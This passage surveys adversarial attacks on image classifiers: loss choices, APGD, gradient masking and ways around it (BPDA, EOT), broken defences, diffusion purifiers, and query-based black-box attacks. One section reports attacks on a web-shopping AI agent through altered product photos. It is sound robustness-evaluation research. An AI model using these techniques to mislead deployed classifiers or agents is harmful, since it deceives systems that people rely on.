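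The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by writing the image as x′ = ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimising u. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any u gives a valid image and the optimiser doesn't need to clip pixels. Clipping can disrupt optimisers that build up momentum from earlier steps.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the objective f with three ways of enforcing the pixel limits. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the logit version needed an average L2 change of 3.47 and cross-entropy needed 4.35, and both always succeeded. Three versions that used probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images. Replacing the change of variables with ordinary projection gave an average of 3.41 with the same logit objective, so most of the improvement seems to come from the logits. The attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier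 attacks.

### When cross-entropy goes flat

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why the choice of objective matters so much. With pᵢ for the probability of class i and zᵢ for its logit, it is

−(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the whole gradient is too. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. The second is roughly half a million times larger, so no single value of c works in both places.

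The masked twin, which multiplies z by 100, is an extreme case. Its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero at (0.5, 0.4), so FGSM returns the image unchanged. But the logit margin between A and B, 300a − 200b, has the gradient (300, −200) everywhere. A signed step that lowers this margin moves the image to (0.3, 0.6) and flips the label, even if the attacker does not know about the multiplication.

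Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, so PGD had little effect. Simply dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better. They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

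DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has logit 7 and the next two have 4 and 1, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 gives the same result. The formula needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used on the two-input example.

The choice of loss can matter on recent models too. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran PGD with different losses on 29 of the most robust public models. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 74.96% under PGD with cross-entropy but 69.52% with a logit margin. This limits the 2017 conjecture about PGD, because maximising cross-entropy does not necessarily find the most errors.

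However, a logit margin isn't always better than cross-entropy. On one ImageNet model it left accuracy at 58.63%, compared with 58.42% for cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues got the lowest accuracy on all 29 models with a margin between probabilities, pₘₐₓ − p_y, where pₘₐₓ is the highest probability of any wrong class. This is surprising, because a targeted version of the same loss was among those that failed so often in 2016. It probably worked here because the 29 models were all adversarially trained, which tends to make networks less confident. On the masked twin the probability margin would be as flat as cross-entropy, so evaluators have good reason to try more than one loss.

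### Automatic step sizes

PGD also requires the attacker to choose a step size. Steps that are too large jump back and forth over good points, and steps that are too small may never reach them. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD soon levels off, so running many iterations is weak evidence that an attack was strong.

Their Auto-PGD (APGD) asks only for the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. Each update also carries over part of the previous movement, with a weight of 0.25. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

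- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together, so the attack explores widely at first and then refines what it has found.

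Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best. Averaged over all the models, the gain from better steps was smaller than the gain from a better loss:

| Loss | Robust accuracy under the best overall PGD version | Robust accuracy under APGD |
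|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The logit margin and DLR performed similarly on average, but on individual models the logit margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

### What evaluators use now

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. An implementation scores 100 if it always matches the smallest change found by any of them. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, two forms of APGD led with about 97.5, and good implementations of BIM and PGD were also in the top five. The worst implementations of FGSM and DeepFool scored 62.9 and 46.8. The L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner also did badly, but the limit on passes puts it at a disadvantage because it normally runs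 for much longer.

An attack's implementation can affect its results as much as the choice of algorithm. On ImageNet, one L-infinity implementation of APGD scored 97.0 and another scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the higher-scoring one used the DLR loss and the other used cross-entropy, but they did not test whether this explained the whole gap.

PGD and APGD are the main gradient-based attacks in evaluations from 2025 and 2026. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report accuracy under fixed-step PGD, but warns that the result is sensitive to the attack's settings. Many researchers use APGD as a stronger test, usually as part of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based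 Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses PGD first and AutoAttack as the harder test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also use AutoAttack.

The older methods have narrower uses. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack alongside AutoAttack. FGSM is too weak to measure robustness, but it is a quick check for masked gradients, since an iterated attack should normally do more damage than a single step. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses it this way and finds it weaker than 20-step PGD, as expected. PGD has largely replaced BIM, and DeepFool is mainly of historical interest. Researchers are still trying to improve on APGD, and *SDM* (2026)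 proposes another gradient-based attack for evaluating robustness.

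## Gradient masking and how it was undone

Many early defences stopped gradient-based attacks by leaving the attacker no usable gradients, but small changes to the model's inputs still produced wrong labels. Researchers call this gradient masking.

### From a missing gradient to a claim of robustness

The reasoning behind such a defence has three steps:

1. The attack needs a useful gradient.
2. The defended model does not supply one.
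3. The model is therefore robust.

Papers rarely state this so openly. More often they report that several strong attacks failed and treat the failure as a property of the model. But steps 1 and 2 concern only one way of searching for a wrong label, while robustness depends on whether a wrong label exists within the budget. Step 2 is also usually broader than the evidence for it, which is that one program, using one loss, returned a gradient close to zero at the starting image.

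The masked twin, which multiplies z = 3a − 2b by 100, meets both conditions but still isn't robust. Its computed cross-entropy gradient at (0.5, 0.4) is zero, yet it assigns the label B to (0.3, 0.6), which is within a budget of 0.2.

The true gradient is about (−1.2 × 10⁻²⁸, 0.8 × 10⁻²⁸), which 32-bit floating-point numbers can store. The program gets zero instead because it rounds p, the probability of class A, to 1 before subtracting it from 1. An attacker who computes 1 − p directly, as 1/(1 + e⁷⁰), gets the correct signs, and FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. The twin's apparent robustness therefore depends on how the attacker's code computes 1 − p.

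### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using two networks of the same size. Their method adds a temperature T to the softmax, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities:

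pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The training then goes as follows:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images and record its probabilities at that temperature. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network, the student, to reproduce these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
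4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the student from becoming overconfident, which would make its outputs less sensitive to changes in the input. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivative of every probability with respect to every input. They assumed that the student's weights would preserve this low sensitivity after step 4, but acknowledged that this needed more analysis.

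Defensive distillation appeared to work well at first. The test attack made large changes to a few pixels, at most 112 input values per image. At temperature T = 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature tested. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

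With distillation, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without it. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, as their theory predicted. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot hold numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, so many of those gradients may have rounded to zero.

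#### Why the student is a masked twin

The derivation assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. Suppose the two-input classifier has to give class A a probability of 0.668 at T = 100. Because the softmax divides the logit by 100, the network must learn a logit of 70 instead of 0.7. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax uses the full logit of 70, which produces the masked twin.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found this growth in real networks. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. They then repeated the few-pixel attack with the logits divided by T before the softmax, plus two smaller changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, altering about 36 pixels in each. It succeeded on 86% of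 images for an undistilled network, though they say this comparison is not quite fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

The logit-margin attack that Carlini and Wagner published a month later always succeeded on distilled networks, but it needed larger changes than on ordinary ones. For random targets, the average L2 change was a quarter larger on MNIST and nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60. Even 0.60 is still only about a third of the L2 length of changing every pixel value by 8/255. On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find (the correlation was −0.05).

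Switching to logits did not make every attack work. An earlier version of the few-pixel attack already used them and also failed on distilled networks. It gave a change in the logit of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the logit of a likely one, and the distilled networks' logits, which were 100 times larger, made this flaw worse. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

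 A follow-up, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), concedes that attackers can evade the original method, links this to gradient masking and proposes a revised version.

### Saturated and non-differentiable models

Distillation saturates only the final softmax. In 2017, Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli trained networks whose internal units also operated on the flat parts of their response curves. These networks resisted gradient-based attacks on MNIST without any training on adversarial examples. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replied that the attacks had failed because of limited numerical precision, and that stabilising the gradient computation with a simple change made them succeed.

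Sigmoid units near saturation can make gradients too small for the available numerical precision. A sigmoid unit with output s has slope s(1 − s), so an output of 0.9999 gives a slope of about 0.0001. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so ten such layers contribute a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

Better arithmetic cannot help when the gradient really is zero. Suppose the two-input classifier rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before it computes z. A tiny change in a or b usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Decision trees have the same property because they compare inputs with fixed thresholds. In both cases, the label still changes when an input moves far enough, but an attacker needs another way to find the right direction.

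### Obfuscated gradients and the ways around them

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as sometimes happens in adversarial training with single-step attacks. Athalye's team found that designers obfuscate gradients in three ways, often unintentionally, and offered a way to overcome each.

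#### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no derivative or because its arithmetic is unstable. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model normally to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step g returns roughly the image it received, the simplest approximation is to treat its derivative as 1:

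∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The rounding classifier rounds the input (0.52, 0.41) to (0.5, 0.4). BPDA uses the ordinary gradient at the rounded point, so it lowers a and raises b. Two signed steps of 0.1 move the real input to (0.32, 0.61). The classifier rounds this to (0.3, 0.6), computes z = −0.3 and outputs B.

The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The forward pass should still use the real g, because in the cases Athalye and colleagues tried, using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack either many times less effective or completely ineffective.

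#### Stochastic gradients

Some defences change the image or the network at random each time they run. A gradient from one run then describes a model that the attacker will probably never meet again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average behaviour instead. For a random transformation t,

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))],

so the attacker computes the gradient for several random draws and averages them.

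Suppose a defence randomises the weight on b, using −3 with probability 3/4 and +1 otherwise. At (0.5, 0.4) the logit is either 0.3 or 1.9, so the label is always A. An attacker who uses the gradient from a single run has a one in four chance of moving b the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over more runs makes this mistake less likely, because the average weight is −2, as in the original classifier. At (0.3, 0.6) the defended classifier outputs B three times out of four on average. An attack on a randomised model can therefore succeed on some runs and fail on others, so evaluators have to state how they count a success.

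#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence that runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, behaves like an extremely deep network, so its gradients can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Athalye and colleagues get around this by reparameterisation, which restricts the attacker's search to inputs that the defence g leaves unchanged. They look for a differentiable function h such that g(h(u)) = h(u) for every u, then follow the gradient of f(h(u)), where f is the classifier, without differentiating g.

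For example, a preprocessor might move every input onto the line a + b = 0.9 in hundreds of small steps. The attacker writes the points on that line as (u, 0.9 − u), which turns the logit into 5u − 1.8. Lowering u from 0.5 to 0.35 gives the point (0.35, 0.55), where the logit is −0.05. The preprocessor passes this adversarial example through unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues checked how common the problem was by examining the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

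| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detects unusual distances to neighbouring inputs) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 5% |
| Input transformations (JPEG compression, cropping, rebuilding the image from clean patches and others) | ImageNet, 0.005 L2, averaged over pixels | 0% |
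| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random units) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a similar generated one) | MNIST, 0.005 L2, averaged over pixels | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 47% |
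| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 L-infinity | 15% |

Only the two kinds of adversarial training at the bottom of the table did not obfuscate gradients, and the study could not refute their claims. The accuracies are not directly comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. The table leaves out versions of several defences that were combined with adversarial training.

Thermometer encoding is a clear case of a defence that reduced robustness. With ten levels, it writes a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000. This breaks the near-linearity that FGSM exploits, but the encoding is also not differentiable. The original paper reported 50% accuracy under an attack designed for the encoded inputs, or 80% after adversarial training with that attack. BPDA cut these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD adversarial training without the encoding achieves more than 30%, probably because the encoded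 network had trained only against a weak attack.

The designers of random resizing and padding overestimated how hard their defence would be to attack. It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 different results. The designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a fresh sample of patterns at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

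The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used only single-step attacks. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero broke the defence. Evading the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality required no special gradient. The detector missed adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues had built against the undefended classifier, provided the classifier mislabelled them with high confidence. Its designers had argued that it was hard to evade, though they had not proposed it as a defence.

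Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They used reparameterisation to find adversarial examples among the images its generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest generated image, and its errors often made the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. BPDA also broke PixelDefend, so the study gives much less evidence for reparameterisation as a practical attack than for the other two remedies.

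### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masked gradients:

- **Single-step attacks beat iterated ones.** The iterated attack has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.**
- **Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images.** Without a limit, the attacker can turn any image into one from another class.
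- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.**
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.**

The original results for thermometer encoding already contained one of these signs. Adversarial examples built on another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. The masked twin shows another sign, because about one random point in 21 within a budget of 0.2 around (0.5, 0.4) gets the label B, yet FGSM with the rounded gradient finds none. Random sampling is far less informative for real images, because random noise has little effect on them.

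Researchers soon began treating the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence's robustness was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues cite a series of such papers in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues supplied a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

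Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. With a budget of 4/255, ten steps of PGD left the plain network at 50.9% accuracy and one noisy version at 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy version fell to 44.5%, below the plain network. The same reversal under PGD appeared in every variant they tried, including a different architecture on all 1,000 classes.

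Noise of this kind makes each gradient step less effective but not useless. Iterated attacks can still beat single-step ones and larger budgets can still help, so the expected orderings may all hold. The absence of all five signs is therefore only weak evidence against masking, although any one of them is good evidence for it. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the test, but accept that even this may miss some cases.

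### Diffusion models as purifiers

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are early examples of purification, in which a defender cleans the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, the best-known method, first mixes the input x with random noise,

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

and then runs the diffusion model to recover a clean image. The noise should drown the adversarial change, and the model should return something close to a natural picture. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

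A diffusion purifier such as DiffPure is random and very deep. The attacker has to differentiate through dozens of denoising steps, and storing what backpropagation needs for all of them takes too much memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) lists 70.64% as the accuracy first reported for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

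BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG compression and blurring return almost the image they received, so treating their derivative as 1 is reasonable. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation is inaccurate for them.

The attacker can use less memory, but more time, by saving only the intermediate image after each denoising step and recomputing the steps one by one while working backwards. This technique, gradient checkpointing, gives the exact gradient if the code is right. *ADBM* (2024) used it with many EOT samples after finding earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found errors in the existing checkpointing code. Because of rounding, some programs could run the denoiser at slightly different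 time steps in the forward and backward passes, and others averaged too few random samples.

#### How to count success against a random purifier

Earlier studies usually purified the final adversarial image once and checked the label, which leaves much to chance. Kassis and colleagues made ten purified copies instead. They counted the defence as broken either if any copy got a wrong label or if the majority did. They tested DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier that also uses the original image to guide the denoising, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255:

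| Purifier | Gradient | Accuracy if one wrong copy counts | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

Treating the defence as beaten when one purified copy is misclassified makes sense when an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image, for example to a spam filter. It seems too harsh as a general measure, because a random defence will eventually fail with enough tries. Du and colleagues object similarly to stopping an attack at its first lucky success. They averaged the outputs of 50 purified copies and got 42.75% accuracy for DiffPure's type of diffusion model, using exact gradients and a smaller classifier. That is close to Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote figure, so about 40% looks like a fair estimate of the defence's accuracy under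 attack, down from the original 70.64%.

Researchers disagree about why diffusion-based purification still has some robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the exact random noise that the purifier will use, and concludes that the purifier's resistance comes from randomness and that it cannot really remove adversarial changes. *DiffAttack* (2023) lends some support to this view, finding that a purifier with few diffusion steps is more vulnerable, partly because its gradients are easier to compute. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that EOT is at fault, because averaging over all the random paths can obscure the directions that would work on the vulnerable ones, so their attack concentrates on those paths. But when Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients, it beat the standard attack on DiffPure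 by only three images out of 256 and did clearly worse on GDMP. Much of its earlier advantage probably came from the faulty gradients of the attacks it was compared with.

MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy needed the largest correction. The defence generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, and its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original test therefore left out the only path through which the input affects the label. With that path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% accuracy by majority vote over 128 copies, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counts as a failure.

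They also report near-zero accuracy for DiffPure and GDMP under majority voting, but with a different kind of attack. It spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. The same attack reduced an adversarially trained network to 0.78% accuracy, so these results aren't comparable with figures for an 8/255 budget. *TARO* (2026) confirms that a DiffPure variant drops to 0.0% under this attack and reports that its new purifier is much more robust. Given how the earlier claims fared, that result needs independent testing.

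#### Purifiers in front of a shopping agent

The old transformations are still in use as defences for AI agents. In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested them in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* on an agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. The attacker changes each pixel value in the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. People can see the change but still recognise the product.

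JPEG compression kept the agent's accuracy at 40.0% on 60 pages when the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, but accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to optimise through the compression. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% under an attack that averaged over noise draws. With a diffusion purifier, it fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. A version of the purifier with stronger noise limited the drop to 89.2% to 80.8%, but it caused slightly more mistakes on unaltered pages.

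The purifiers' advantage is large, but the attack on them may not have been as strong as possible. In a check on ten pages, the first purifier's accuracy rose from 70% to 75% when the attack budget increased from 8/255 to 24/255. This resembles the fifth warning sign, although the difference amounts to half a page. Tripling the number of attack steps and adding a restart lowered the purifier's accuracy by another 2.5 points on 20 pages, and lowered a simpler diffusion purifier's accuracy by 15 points. Lin and colleagues therefore treat all their figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds.

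## Score-based attacks

A score-based attacker cannot run backpropagation, but can change an image slightly, submit it again and see whether the score of the correct class rises or falls. Some attacks combine many such comparisons into an estimate of the gradient, then follow it as a gradient-based attacker would. Others keep any change that lowers the score, without estimating a gradient. Both kinds can succeed on almost every image when the model has no defence, so their designers compete mainly to use fewer queries.

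### One input value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to work without the model's gradient. ZOO stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function and none of its derivatives. It estimates each entry of the gradient with a central difference:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

Here f is the attacker's objective, h is a small step, and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The attacker evaluates f once with input value i raised by h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two results by 2h.

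On the two-input classifier z = 3a − 2b, the attacker can take f to be the probability of class A and use h = 0.01. At the starting point (0.5, 0.4), moving a to 0.51 gives a probability of 0.6748 and moving it to 0.49 gives 0.6615, so the estimate is

(0.6748 − 0.6615) / 0.02 ≈ 0.665.

The true slope, 3p(1 − p) with p = 0.668, is also 0.665. The same calculation for b gives −0.443. The attacker can therefore estimate the whole gradient with four queries and use its signs to decide to lower a and raise b, as FGSM would.

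The masked twin has logits of 73 and 67 at the same two test points. If the service reports only the rounded probability of the winning class, it returns 1 both times and the estimated slope is 0. If it reports both classes' probabilities without rounding, the attacker can use ZOO's objective, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels out of ln p_A − ln p_B, leaving the difference between the two logits. The estimate is (73 − 67) / 0.02 = 300, the true slope of the twin's logit. Chen and colleagues called the logarithm essential even for ordinary networks, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

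### The cost of a large image

Estimating a full gradient by central differences takes two queries per input value. That is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a 299×299 colour image, the input size of Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps.

Chen and colleagues made ZOO more efficient in several ways. It updates 128 input values at a time instead of estimating the full gradient first. For large images, it searches for a 32×32 colour pattern and enlarges it to cover the image, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. A coarse pattern may not be enough to produce an adversarial example, so on difficult images the attack later increases the resolution to 64×64 and then 128×128, concentrating on the regions that have changed most.

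ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested, with an average L2 change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the original Carlini–Wagner attack. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries per image. In one hard targeted case, ZOO made the network label an image of a bagel "grand piano" after about 3.9 million queries. The same attack failed without the gradual refinement.

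### Random directions

An attacker can also change every input value at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures the slope along it, and multiplies the result by u. Averaging over q directions gives

ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ [(f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)) / 2σ] · uⱼ,

where σ is the step size. For small σ, the part in square brackets is close to uⱼ·∇f. If the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (u·∇f)u over all directions is ∇f, because the entries' effects on one another cancel out.

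Two well-known attacks use this formula with different random directions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws each entry of the direction from a normal distribution. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random.

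Suppose SPSA draws the direction (1, 1) on the two-input classifier. The slope along it is 0.222, so the estimate is (0.222, 0.222), which has the wrong sign for b. The direction (1, −1) has a slope of 1.108 and gives (1.108, −1.108). The average of the two estimates is (0.665, −0.443), which is the full gradient. The first estimate alone would still have helped, because lowering a reduces z by more than lowering b increases it.

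*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) estimates gradients from q random directions to attack text-recognition systems, because each estimate takes 2q queries regardless of the document image's size. However, the estimate is less accurate for larger images. With d input values, q random directions capture only about √(q/d) of the gradient's length, or about 1% for 25 directions on Inception-v3. Larger images therefore need more directions or more steps.

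NES used 50 queries to estimate each gradient, then took a PGD step. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues say NES is two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation methods. They did not compare it directly with ZOO, which minimises the L2 norm and runs for a fixed number of iterations.

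"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" also describes an attack on a classifier that reveals only its top class and that class's probability. The attack starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the image the attacker wants misclassified, while keeping the target class on top. It succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. A similar attack made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a photo of skiers "dog".

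Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to test defences whose gradients were missing or misleading. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the accuracy of the purifier PixelDefend from 75% to below 10%. They point out that SPSA measures the effect of finite changes, whereas a gradient describes only an infinitesimal region. For the masked twin, for example, SPSA with a step of 0.2 and the direction (1, −1) queries (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6). The second point gets the label B, so the attack succeeds before it has computed a gradient estimate.

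### Using what the attacker already knows

A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough for an attack to succeed. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran FGSM with the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of input values and random signs for the rest. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, this single step caused errors on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

They also proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best available method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Real attackers do know something, because the gradient changes slowly during an attack. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for each k-by-k tile of pixels, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor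 of k².

Their attack, Bandits, uses both facts. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient. At each step, it uses two queries to compare slightly different versions of the estimate, shifts the estimate towards the better version, and then moves the image in the direction of the updated estimate. The name comes from bandit optimisation, where a player learns the outcome only of the action they chose.

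In a test on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget and at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and used an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded. Reusing the gradient estimate from the previous step cut the failure rate to 11.6%. Also estimating the gradient over tiles of pixels cut it to 4.6%, with an average of 1,117 queries per success, or 703 on the images that NES had also solved.

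### Keeping whatever lowers the score

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that does not estimate the gradient. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and takes a step of size ε along it. Here ε is not the total budget. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. SimBA uses an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction.

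On the two-input classifier with steps of 0.2, SimBA might first raise a to 0.7, which raises the probability of class A. It then tries a = 0.3, which lowers the probability from 0.668 to 0.525, and keeps that change. Raising b to 0.6 lowers the probability further to 0.426, so the label changes after three queries.

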